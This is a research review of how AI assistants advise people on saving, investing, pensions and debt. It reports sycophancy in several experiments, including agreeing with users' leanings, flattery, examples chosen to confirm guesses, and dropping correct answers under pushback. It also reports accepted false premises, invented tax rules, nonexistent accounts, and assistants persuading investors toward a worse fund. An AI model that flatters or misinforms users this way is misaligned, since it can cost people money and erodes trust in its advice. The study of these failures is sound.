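Assistants mostly recommend that people save more, keep an emergency fund and hold low-cost, diversified share funds, much as an economist would. They are less reliable on the exact rules for tax and pensions. Researchers have hardly tested whether assistants would object to a user's bad plan for a pension or a debt.

### A lifetime of following the advice

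The most thorough evidence on saving comes from *AI Financial Advice*, by the economists Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva, Weidong Lin and Matthew Akuzawa. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults to write to an assistant in their own words, describing their finances and asking how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between shares and safer options. They removed responses that were off topic or looked AI-written, which left 952 sets of prompts.

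They then simulated 1,000 people who asked for advice every year from age 22 to 89 and always followed it. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program picked a prompt by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words.
3. A smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
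4. The program drew that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, and the results became the starting point for the next year.

Gemini 3 Flash produced similar results. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* also lists the newer GPT 5.6 among the models tested and reports the same main conclusions.

In the paper's worked example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings asks for a "somewhat safe" way to invest, with "preferably slow gain". GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund, clearing any expensive debt, saving 15 to 30% of income, and buying either a fund that tracks the whole stock market or one that moves from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. The smaller model used the midpoint of the range, 22.5%, and recorded $6,633 of saving, including $5,633 in shares.

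The same answer added that even $50 to $200 a month would be fine. A reader who took that literally would save $600 to $2,400 a year, far less than the simulated person did. The simulation may therefore overstate how much real readers would save by following the same advice.

### How the advice compares with theory

The advice would move most of the respondents closer to life-cycle theory. A third of them held no shares, while over 99% of the simulated people who followed the advice held some. Shares made up about 65% of the simulated people's savings on average, and that proportion fell after age 45, as theory recommends. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Nearly all the simulated people had a substantial buffer by 30, and they built up over $1 million by 65.

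The advice did worse on finer points. The researchers compared it with the best choices in their economic model and with the advice GPT-5.2 gave in response to a prompt they wrote themselves. That prompt stated the person's full finances, set out assumptions about returns and taxes, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a trained adviser.

| | Ordinary prompts | Researchers' prompt | Economic model |
|---|---|---|---|
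| Saving rates at a multiple of 10% | 31% | 15% | No such rule |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% of savings or less | Over 85% | 9% | Almost none |
| Spending after losing a job | Falls by about half | Falls less and recovers sooner | Barely falls |
| Mix of shares and bonds after markets move | Drifts with the market | Drifts with the market | Goes back to its target |

The 4% in the second row is a popular rule for making savings last through retirement. Suppose a retiree has $1 million in safe savings that earn 2% a year above inflation. If they withdraw $40,000 at the end of each year from 65 to 89, they die with about $359,000 unspent. They could have withdrawn about $51,200 a year instead. However, real retirees don't know when they will die, and some face large care bills or want to leave money to their children. The economic model leaves out care bills and bequests, so the advice was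 perhaps less wrong than the comparison suggests.

The fall in spending after a job loss is harder to defend. When the simulated people's income halved, the advice led them to halve their spending too, even though they had savings to draw on and the answers had usually recommended an emergency fund for this purpose.

The researchers also worked out what preferences would lead a person to choose what GPT-5.2 recommended. In the economic model, people value a lifetime of spending by adding up this term for each year:

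βᵗ × c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

In this formula, *c* is spending, *t* is the number of years from now, γ is aversion to risk, and β is the weight a person gives to each year relative to the one before. Economists usually set β slightly below 1, because people are a little impatient. The advice fitted an ordinary risk aversion of 5.2 but a β of 1.044, so enjoyment thirty years from now counts about 3.6 times as much as the same enjoyment today. A wish to leave an inheritance doesn't explain the high β, because hardly any respondents mentioned one. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may in effect be paternalistic, recommending more saving than people would choose for themselves. β fell to 0.99 with the researchers' own prompt.

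### Did the assistants tell people what they wanted to hear?

The researchers see their results as evidence against validation bias. They point out that developers don't train these models to improve household finances, so the models might have reinforced people's habits or told them what they wanted to hear to keep them engaged. But the advice differed from what most respondents were doing, and it recommended spending so little that an assistant trying to please people probably wouldn't have given it.

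The answers also raised subjects that users hadn't. Only 6% of respondents mentioned emergency funds or ready cash, but 83% of the answers did. Bonds came up in 10% of prompts and 54% of answers.

This tests validation only indirectly, though, because the survey asked people to request advice rather than defend a plan. Most of the prompts were open questions. Vereckey quotes a typical one about where to invest "starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after". Only 3.9% of respondents mentioned cryptocurrency and 1.5% mentioned individual stocks, so GPT-5.2 had few risky plans to challenge. Nobody pushed back on its answers either, because each request started a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

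The advice is also compared with people's current behaviour, which may differ from what they want to hear. Somebody with no savings who asks how to invest probably already thinks they should be investing. Advice to buy an index fund would change their behaviour but still agree with what they already think.

GPT-5.2's answer to the 22-year-old shows how hard validation bias can be to identify. It repeated the user's phrase "slow gain" as a heading and recommended funds that hold mostly shares under it, without mentioning that such funds can lose a third of their value in a bad year. The recommendation was close to what theory advises for a young worker, but the user could easily have believed it was the safe option they had asked for.

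The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 gives sensible advice to people who ask an open question, but much weaker evidence about how it responds to someone who has already decided to put a pension into one fund.

### Different advice for men and women

One part of the study does show that cues about the user affect the advice. Simulated people had about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 when the simulation used only prompts written by women than when it used only prompts written by men. Both groups saved almost exactly the same amount, but GPT-5.2 recommended putting 3.5 percentage points less of their money into risky assets when the prompts were written by women.

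Women's prompts more often mentioned debt, fixed-term deposits and credit unions, while men's more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies. To separate the effect of the question from the effect of gender itself, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each one at random, and then estimated:

risky share = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says "woman") + average for similar people

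About two-thirds of the difference (*D* = −0.92 percentage points) came from men and women asking different questions, and about one-third (*S* = −0.54) came from GPT-5.2 answering the same question differently. For somebody with $100,000, the label alone moved $540 out of risky assets.

This is a small effect, and being a woman isn't a leaning. But in the experiment, GPT-5.2 adjusted its advice to a fact that the user hadn't connected to the question. It may have inferred that women want less risk, much as a model can guess a user's preferences from a stored profile. Choukhmane told Vereckey that some differences may be justified, because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, and that a model should ideally state such inferences openly. However, a longer retirement is arguably a reason to hold more shares, and GPT-5.2 recommended fewer for women. University of Georgia's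 *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which advice also varied with the gender and race of a hypothetical client, though the advice wasn't necessarily incorrect.

The two-thirds of the difference that came from the questions is harder to judge, because more cautious advice is probably right for a person who mentions debt but not for one who simply doesn't know the word "portfolio". The simulation used the same sequence of pay changes, job losses and market returns for every group, but prompts by people with low financial literacy still led to about $46,000 less wealth at 60, again because of a smaller share in risky assets. Prompts by people who had never asked an AI about money led to about $100,000 less, mostly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they save less.

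### Questions that contain a mistake

A more direct test is to put an error in the question and see whether the assistant corrects it. Which?, a British consumer organisation, did this in September 2025 with a question about Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), in which British savers pay no tax on interest or gains. It asked, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", although the allowance was £20,000.

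ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

ChatGPT and Copilot accepted a false premise, which is a form of validation. But they may have made the mistake because they lacked the correct ISA limit, not because they were deferring to the user. Which? does not report asking each assistant separately for the limit, which could tell these explanations apart. If an assistant answered £20,000 but still planned for £25,000, it would have gone along with the user despite having the correct figure.

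The result also rests on very few answers. Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six tools and reviewed 228 responses. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, so each tool must have answered each question just once. Still, Meta AI caught the mistake despite having the lowest overall score, 55%, while Copilot missed it despite scoring 68%. An assistant can be fairly accurate overall and still fail to question a user's assumption.

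This mistake would probably cost little. If the extra £5,000 earned 4% a year and lost its tax exemption, a basic-rate taxpayer would owe at most about £40 a year. A false belief about the tax on withdrawing a whole pension could cost thousands.

Which? also ran a test that covered only money. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviews Josh Wilson, the journalist who put 15 popular questions to five tools. The tools explained equity release (borrowing against a home in later life) and the state pension well. When Wilson asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, most asked about his income and savings, as a human adviser would. But some recommended savings accounts that didn't exist.

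In the scores published by Which?, Gemini came first with 68% and Perplexity came joint last with 60%, although Perplexity had topped the broader test. Such rankings seem to depend heavily on the questions asked.

Wilson advises users to give feedback and ask a chatbot to double-check doubtful answers. That is reasonable if the user then checks the sources. However, in the experiments on company accounts and T-shirt prices, some models abandoned a good answer when a user questioned it, so a change of answer doesn't show that the first one was wrong.

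### The test that found 57% of answers wrong

In September 2026, several outlets reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure in Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general-purpose chatbots. Its chief executive also wants the FCA to regulate AI, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

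Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects including pensions, tax, student loans, mortgages and debt. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that the headline figure leaves out one retired model.

Saturn graded very strictly, passing an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question has eight required points and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test. A human adviser answering from memory might fail many of these questions too.

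Randall's breakdown of the failures suggests that "wrong or incomplete" would describe the headline 57% better than "wrong". Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Together, these make up about 32% of all answers, while about 25% of all answers failed for other reasons. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures, or about 3.5% of all answers.

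Even so, some of the errors were serious. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), relays two examples from the *Financial Times*. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule incorrectly, an error that could have cost the user £17,500. In another test, a model's answer included a made-up rule that borrowers can stop repaying a British student loan by moving abroad.

Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of the time overall but 67% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. People who can't afford an adviser are probably the least likely to pay for a better model.

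None of this measures validation, since an answer that leaves out a tax charge is dangerous whether or not the user hoped to hear there was no charge.

### Retirement decisions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether assistants validate a user's leaning on any of the main retirement decisions, such as buying an annuity (which turns savings into an income for life), giving up a secure pension, withdrawing money early, or choosing when to claim Social Security. In an FCA survey that 金融界 cites, about a fifth of British adults were willing to let AI make financial decisions for them, with demand concentrated in debt, pensions and investments.

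Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) describes a small study in which researchers gave two old versions of ChatGPT 21 invented cases, and a financial planner, Sterling Raskie, judged the answers. In one case, a man with cancer had used up his savings on medical bills and was withdrawing money early from his workplace pension. ChatGPT-4.0 didn't validate his decision; it replied in a compassionate tone that such a withdrawal should be a last resort, but offered no practical alternative.

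Another case in the study is closer to validation. To pay for his daughter's medical care, a salesman had secretly added 0.25% to his invoices for 25 years and made $5 million. ChatGPT-3.5 answered unequivocally that this was illegal, while ChatGPT-4.0 wrote only that it "could be considered embezzlement". The researchers had given ChatGPT-4.0 an added instruction describing it as an empathetic and friendly adviser, and they suspect that this softened the answer. But they changed the model and the instruction at the same time, so either could be the cause.

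The decision about when to claim Social Security would suit a proper test of validation bias. Under current rules, an American born in 1960 or later who is due $2,000 a month at 67 can claim $1,400 a month at 62 or wait until 70 for $2,480. Ignoring investment returns, waiting pays more in total to anyone who lives beyond about 80. A researcher could invent two single 62-year-olds with enough savings to wait, one healthy and one seriously ill. Each would ask for advice twice, once keen to claim now and once keen to wait. A good assistant's advice would depend on the person's health, not on which option they were keen on.

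### Debt

There is even less evidence on debt. In *AI Financial Advice*, the simulated people can't borrow. If respondents mentioned debts, the researchers kept them in the prompts so GPT-5.2 could take them into account, but they counted repayments as part of spending and didn't measure whether the advice on debt was good. The tests by Which?, Saturn and Raskie's team all included questions about debt, but none varied what the borrower wanted to do.

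No controlled test seems to have measured validation in answers about debt consolidation, payday loans, buy-now-pay-later plans, or borrowing to invest. The $50,000 cryptocurrency loan comes from a single worked example, which shows that a model can give in to a borrower but not how often models do so.

Debt consolidation would be a useful case to test because the same loan can save or cost the user money, depending on how much they pay each month. Suppose a user owes $10,000 on credit cards at 24% and is paying $392 a month, which would clear the debt in three years. They want to replace it with a seven-year loan at 14%. The monthly payment falls to $187, but the total interest rises from about $4,100 to $5,700. If the user takes the loan and keeps paying $392 a month, they clear the debt in about two and a half years and pay about $1,900 in interest.

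An assistant that congratulates a user on freeing up $205 a month by choosing a longer loan is correct about the payment but leaves out the extra $1,600 in interest. However, a user who can't afford $392 a month may need the longer loan, so a grader would have to know the user's income and essential bills to judge the answer.

Answers about payday loans would be harder to grade. Paying $45 to borrow $300 for two weeks works out at about 390% a year, and most advisers would object. But the loan may still be the best choice available to someone who will lose their job unless they repair their car by Monday. In that case, an assistant that agreed to the loan after asking about cheaper options would be giving good advice.

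## Does an agreeable assistant push people further towards what they already wanted?

An ordinary assistant doesn't usually push people further towards what they already wanted, at least when the decision is new to them. In the largest experiment on the subject, people who talked to an agreeable assistant moved slightly away from their leaning, compared with people who decided alone. With a more sycophantic version of the assistant, most of this effect disappeared and people were surer that their leaning was right. Smaller experiments have found that people sometimes use an assistant to confirm what they already believe.

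### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a list of thirty. They took the list from earlier research, so they couldn't favour tasks where flattery seemed likely to work. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on what the person wanted, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund. In most tasks, participants' pay depended on what they chose.

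Before deciding, participants recorded which of two directions they were leaning in. They then made the choice alone, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to a more sycophantic one, with the condition chosen at random. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks. The conversations lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary assistant's instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT. The sycophantic assistant had the same instructions plus a line telling it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

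The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. About 62 in every 100 of its arguments supported the user's leaning, 63% more than opposed it. It also agreed with users and flattered them, on average, in each of the thirty tasks.

In one conversation about the $1,000, a participant leaning towards savings told the ordinary assistant that a 15% fall in the fund would bother them. The assistant suggested keeping 80% in savings and said peace of mind was worth a lot. It gave three reasons for preferring savings and one for preferring the fund. The participant put $200 in the fund. In another conversation, the sycophantic assistant praised a participant leaning towards the fund, but later suggested an even split. That participant put $650 in the fund.

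### How the researchers measured polarisation

Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarisation of choices as the gap between the average choices of people leaning one way and people leaning the other. Because the tasks used different units, such as dollars and hours, the researchers divided each gap by the standard deviation of the choices people made alone, a measure of how much those choices varied.

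Suppose the standard deviation for the $1,000 decision is $300. The averages below are invented, but they move by the same number of standard deviations as the real averages did across all thirty tasks.

| Condition | Average in the fund, leaning towards the fund | Average in the fund, leaning towards savings | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $650 | $342 | $308 | |
| Ordinary assistant | $616 | $373 | $243 | −$65 |
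| More sycophantic assistant | $646 | $348 | $298 | −$10 |

The ordinary assistant reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations (65 ÷ 300), closing about a fifth of the gap. The sycophantic assistant's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push choices apart. Only 10% predicted a depolarisation as large as the one observed. The ordinary assistant drew choices together in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically significant in only 10. Some evidence of polarisation appeared in only one task, where people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

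The headline figure probably overstates the effect somewhat. Three tasks offered only two options, so people already leaning towards one could keep it or switch, but couldn't move further towards it. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's confidence instead of their choices for those tasks, the overall effect fell to about 0.14 standard deviations.

Depolarisation isn't always an improvement. If a 25-year-old saving for retirement leans towards the fund, and someone who needs the money next year leans towards savings, moving both towards the middle makes both worse off. But people seemed to learn something from the ordinary assistant, because their errors on tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

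The experiment also can't show how many people moved further towards their leaning while the average moved the other way, because participants recorded only a direction at the start and not the amount they had in mind.

### The decisions about money

Conlon and Schwardmann class five of the thirty tasks as financial. Two are the $1,000 decision and the tax bill. In the other three, people forecast what an investment in large American companies would be worth in three years, divided $2 between taking it now and saving it for a week at 2% interest, and said how much extra they would pay to lease a hybrid car.

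The tables combine the results for these five tasks. The ordinary assistant drew choices together by 0.15 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 for all thirty tasks on the same measure. With only five tasks, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a depolarisation of 0.32 to a polarisation of 0.02. The sycophantic assistant drew choices together by a similar amount, 0.12, but that estimate is even less certain. Experts who predicted results for individual tasks had expected a polarisation of about 0.07 on the financial ones.

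Nearly all the change came from people who were leaning towards the higher figure, such as more money in the fund or a higher payment for the hybrid. Talking to the ordinary assistant lowered their choices by 0.17 standard deviations, and even the sycophantic one lowered them by 0.19. People leaning towards the lower figure hardly changed their choices. A higher figure doesn't mean more risk in every task, so these results don't show that assistants make people more cautious.

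The stakes were also low. The savings task involved $2, and no money depended on the market forecast or the car lease. None of the five resembles the $50,000 cryptocurrency loan.

### What the extra sycophancy changed

The added instruction raised the share of arguments on the user's side from 62% to 77%. Choices then ended up about as far apart as when people decided alone. This suggests that sycophancy can affect people's choices, since more of it removed a benefit they would otherwise have had.

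The sycophantic assistant affected people's confidence more than their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how sure they were that the best decision lay in the direction they already leaned. The two groups' answers were 0.12 standard deviations further apart with the sycophantic assistant than when participants decided alone, and slightly closer together with the ordinary assistant. People who feel surer may put off getting a second opinion or borrow more next time, but the experiment ended too soon to show either.

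With the instruction, GPT-4o still drew choices together by about 0.1 standard deviations, while GPT-5.2 had no detectable effect in either direction. Without it, GPT-5.2 had moderated choices at least as much as GPT-4o. Perhaps the newer model follows instructions better. If so, a company that tells its financial app to be encouraging could lose more of the moderating benefit by using a newer model.

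Participants didn't prefer the sycophantic assistant. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale, enjoyed it very slightly less, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that companies can always win customers by adding flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred affirming answers to critical ones. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared an agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one, and people may already get about as much agreement as they want.

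The researchers also sent their opening messages to 54 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. The researchers found no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

People who used AI at least weekly were more depolarised than people who used it less often, perhaps because they know how to discount the praise or because they take the advice more seriously. Either way, the result does not support the fear that the people most exposed to sycophancy are the most easily swayed by it.

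### Why agreeable advice can still moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the useful information in the answers outweighed the slant. A person who leans towards the share fund has probably already thought about its higher returns, so hearing about them again changes little, but a sentence about a possible 15% fall may be new to them. An assistant can therefore give more arguments for the option a person prefers than against it and still move them away from it.

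They also consider whether mild flattery makes people more willing to listen to an objection, and whether users have learned to discount an assistant's praise, much as buyers discount an advertisement.

Annoyance at flattery doesn't explain why people moved away from their leaning, because the more sycophantic assistant moved them less. Extra thinking time doesn't explain it either, because the effect was no larger on tasks where people took longer.

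The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did. This result fits the MIT researchers' distinction between numerical and verbal sycophancy, and suggests that an assistant's warm tone does less harm than leaving out arguments against a plan.

### How selective examples create certainty

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user, because it chooses examples to fit what the user has said.

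Suppose an investor knows that a fund beats the market either in three years out of four or in only one year out of four, and considers the two equally likely. The investor tells an assistant they suspect the fund is the good kind. To be agreeable, the assistant describes years typical of a good fund. If the first year it describes is a winning one, a rational investor's belief that the fund is good rises from 50% to 75%, and if it is a losing one the belief falls to 25%. Since three-quarters of the described years are winning ones, the belief averages 62.5%:

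0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% = 62.5%

After six winning years and two losing ones, the expected proportion, the investor is 98.8% sure that the fund is the good kind. But another investor who first suspected that it was the bad kind would become just as sure of that. If half the investors start with each suspicion, their average belief stays at 50%, so they have learned nothing about the fund even though most of them now feel certain.

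The investors' only mistake is to treat the examples as a fair sample. They don't need to be vain or want a particular answer. The argument would fail if users realised that the assistant was choosing examples to suit them, and Conlon and Schwardmann think users may realise this in practice.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they made a guess and GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would learn nothing from 8-10-12, but 2-8-14 would prove the guess wrong.

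| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the user | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

With no special instruction, the assistant did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the random group than the others, which may have made its result look slightly better, but probably not by enough to explain a fivefold difference.

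The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it doesn't show that people would have done better alone. Participants also got all their evidence from the assistant, but an investor can look up a fund's full record. The danger is probably greatest when someone asks an assistant for examples, such as people who got rich by borrowing to buy bitcoin, and doesn't look anywhere else.

### When people look for confirmation

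Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested investment decisions directly in *The double-edged mind*. LeCompte (2026) describes their design in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*. Participants first chose between a standard share fund, a similar fund selected on environmental and social criteria, and risk-free cash, knowing only the name of each investment. They then reconsidered their choice with a search engine, an assistant based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, or no additional source. Those who chose a fund received a payment that depended on its return.

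People with the assistant were significantly more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested than those in either other group. They seem to have found investing less difficult and felt more confident about their choices. This probably benefits savers who keep everything in cash because they are nervous, and it fits the advice GPT-5.2 gave in the simulations of lifetime saving, which was to hold diversified shares.

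But the assistant also helped people confirm and strengthen beliefs that the experiment had given them. Damm and colleagues conclude that users can get even an unbiased assistant to validate what they want to believe. On this account, much of the slant comes from the users' questions. Someone who wants to believe in the ethical fund can ask why such funds do well and get an accurate answer that leaves out the years when they did badly.

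The sample was small for comparing groups. If the 374 participants were split evenly, each group had about 125 people, and a difference of less than roughly 12 percentage points between two groups could easily have been due to chance. Planting the beliefs makes it possible to show that the experiment caused the confirmation, but planted beliefs differ from a conviction someone brings to the assistant after months of reading about an investment.

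### When the assistant favours one fund

An assistant can also steer people with its own recommendation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran an experiment with 3,700 people, most of them investors and the rest human advisers or stand-ins for a bank. Investors decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%.

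The better fund depended on the size of the payments. For an investor paying in 100 each time, the fees would leave 89.2 in the first fund and 91.2 in the second, before any growth. For one paying in 45, they would leave 39.1 and 37.8. One fund was better for a given investor whatever the market did, so choosing the other was a mistake regardless of how much risk the person liked.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The researchers randomly told each adviser which fund to promote, paying the human ones a commission if they succeeded:

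| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 87% | 34% |
| Assistant presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

When the researchers asked neutrally, the assistant, based on GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99% of the time. The assistants and the professional human advisers both argued mostly about fees, but an AI model that rated the conversations with the type of adviser hidden scored the assistants as more persuasive. The comparison with the professionals is tentative because only 200 investors received their advice.

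In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Knowing this made no detectable difference. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bonus, so although they had reason to be suspicious, they couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. A plainer warning, such as "the bank earns more if you choose this fund", might work better. Herweg argues in a University of Bayreuth statement (2026) that disclosing the use of AI isn't enough, and that the aims built into the system matter most.

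The assistants promoted a fund regardless of what the investor thought, and the researchers didn't record which fund each investor leaned towards. But the results for investors who paid in smaller amounts give some idea of what happens when an assistant backs a popular mistake. Without advice, 72% of them chose the worse fund, perhaps because they noticed only its lower percentage fee. That share rose to 84% when the neutral assistant promoted the worse fund and fell to 26% when it promoted the better one.

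Backing the mistake therefore made the result 12 percentage points worse, while correcting it made the result 46 points better. Most of these investors would have made the mistake anyway, so an assistant that agreed with them would do harm mainly by failing to correct them.

Investors who paid in larger amounts had more to lose. About 88% of them chose correctly on their own, but this ability gave them little protection against a persuasive argument for a bad choice. Only 48% chose correctly when the neutral assistant promoted the worse fund.

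### What happened in real portfolios

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) examines what people do with their savings, which experiments with small payments can't show. It uses trading records from an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Investors adopted the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare portfolio changes among people who had started using it with those among people who hadn't.

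Investors who adopted the assistant increased their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, worth about $430 a year on a portfolio of $100,000. It fell by 1.01 points for investors with the least diversified portfolios. Portfolios improved on average, although Baldinger had considered that sycophantic answers might affirm what investors already believed and leave their behaviour unchanged.

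This is some of the strongest evidence against the worry, because it involves real money and the people who most needed to change did so. However, investors chose when to start using the assistant. A person who had just decided to sell some stocks and buy an index fund might have turned to it for help with the details. In that case, the assistant would have been agreeing with a sensible plan the person already had. It could also have endorsed some investors' bad plans without this being visible in the averages.

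### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare the assistant with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no assistant, and even their sycophantic version barely changed people's choices. Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary assistant with one that supplied better evidence, and the ordinary one did worse. These results can both be true, since an agreeable assistant may be no worse than deciding alone but much worse than an assistant that challenges mistakes.

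Who frames the question probably matters too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the researchers wrote the opening message, and participants sent it unedited in about 86% of conversations. The message about the $1,000 described both options, including the fund's higher returns and greater risk, which invited the assistant to discuss both sides. In Damm and colleagues' experiment, people could steer the conversation with their own prompts, as the cryptocurrency borrower does by asking only about rates.

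The leanings in these experiments were also new. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had read about each decision only minutes before, and had no reputation or past losses to defend. The researchers suggest that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices tied to identity or self-image. For example, someone who has told friends for years that bitcoin will make them rich may respond quite differently to one sentence about risk.

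Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, provide some indirect evidence on beliefs people already hold. In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, some talked with an assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. The assistant generally advised cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. An assistant may therefore change what people do more easily than how they think the economy works, though the experiment didn't test sycophancy.

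The amount of new information in the answer may matter most. In the number puzzle, a sequence that fitted the person's guess told them almost nothing, while a random one could expose the error. In the thirty decisions, more than a third of the ordinary assistant's arguments went against the user's leaning. Across those decisions, the moderating effect was about 0.011 standard deviations smaller for each extra percentage point of supporting arguments. If that relationship held at higher percentages, the effect would disappear once about four-fifths of the arguments supported the user, and an assistant that gave only supporting arguments would push choices apart by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is a rough projection, and even the sycophantic assistant averaged just under four-fifths supporting arguments.

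## What makes an assistant challenge a mistaken belief about money?

Explicitly telling an assistant to correct the user is the strongest remedy researchers have tested for mistaken beliefs about money. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found that an assistant told to correct a financial misconception weakened people's belief in it by about 49 points on a 200-point scale. An assistant told only to discuss the misconception had no detectable effect on the average belief, but it left more people holding the belief more strongly than before, an effect called entrenchment.

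### Correcting, discussing and reflecting

Ross and colleagues ran three preregistered studies with American adults in full-time work. Participants rated ten common misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without knowing that experts consider them mistaken. Examples included the beliefs that commission-free trading costs nothing and that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. Each person then explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. Their explanation opened a conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the opposite view and given it a summary of finance professors' reasons for that view.

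In the first study, 239 people also talked to the assistant about a neutral opinion they held strongly, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. Belief in the financial misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral opinion. The correction still held ten days later among the 41% who came back. On average, people ended up undecided about the misconception rather than rejecting it.

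The second study randomly assigned people to four groups, with 721 remaining after exclusions:

| Between the two ratings | Change in belief, compared with the unrelated task | Entrenched by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant told to correct the belief | −49 | 8.3% |
| Assistant told only to discuss it | +2 (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Wrote out their own reasons for it | +1 (not significant) | 19.6% |
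| Unrelated task | | 10.8% |

Discussion therefore entrenched about one additional person in six. The average hardly moved, so the conversations seem to have made other people less sure.

To explain the entrenchment, the researchers asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each misconception and with a matching correct statement. On average, it agreed with several of the misconceptions, and its ratings of the same statement sometimes ranged from agreement to disagreement. The model could therefore have supported a person's mistaken belief when they discussed it. Ross and colleagues also suggest that discussing a belief without challenging it makes the belief look reasonable, but they didn't test this.

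Another explanation is that the researchers had told the assistant that held the discussions to stay neutral and not to change the person's mind. Even a model that recognised the mistake would have had reason to keep quiet. In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, So says the result shows how little an off-the-shelf model corrects people, and blames sycophancy. The experiment doesn't establish that, because an off-the-shelf model hasn't been told to be neutral.

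The 49-point effect also reflects more than the instruction to correct. Only the correcting assistant had the professors' reasoning, and according to the paper, only the people using it had a conversation of several turns. The researchers also excluded 41 people from this group for sending fewer than three relevant messages, but didn't apply this rule to the other groups. If those 41 had changed no more than people doing the unrelated task, the effect would have been about 38 points, which is still large.

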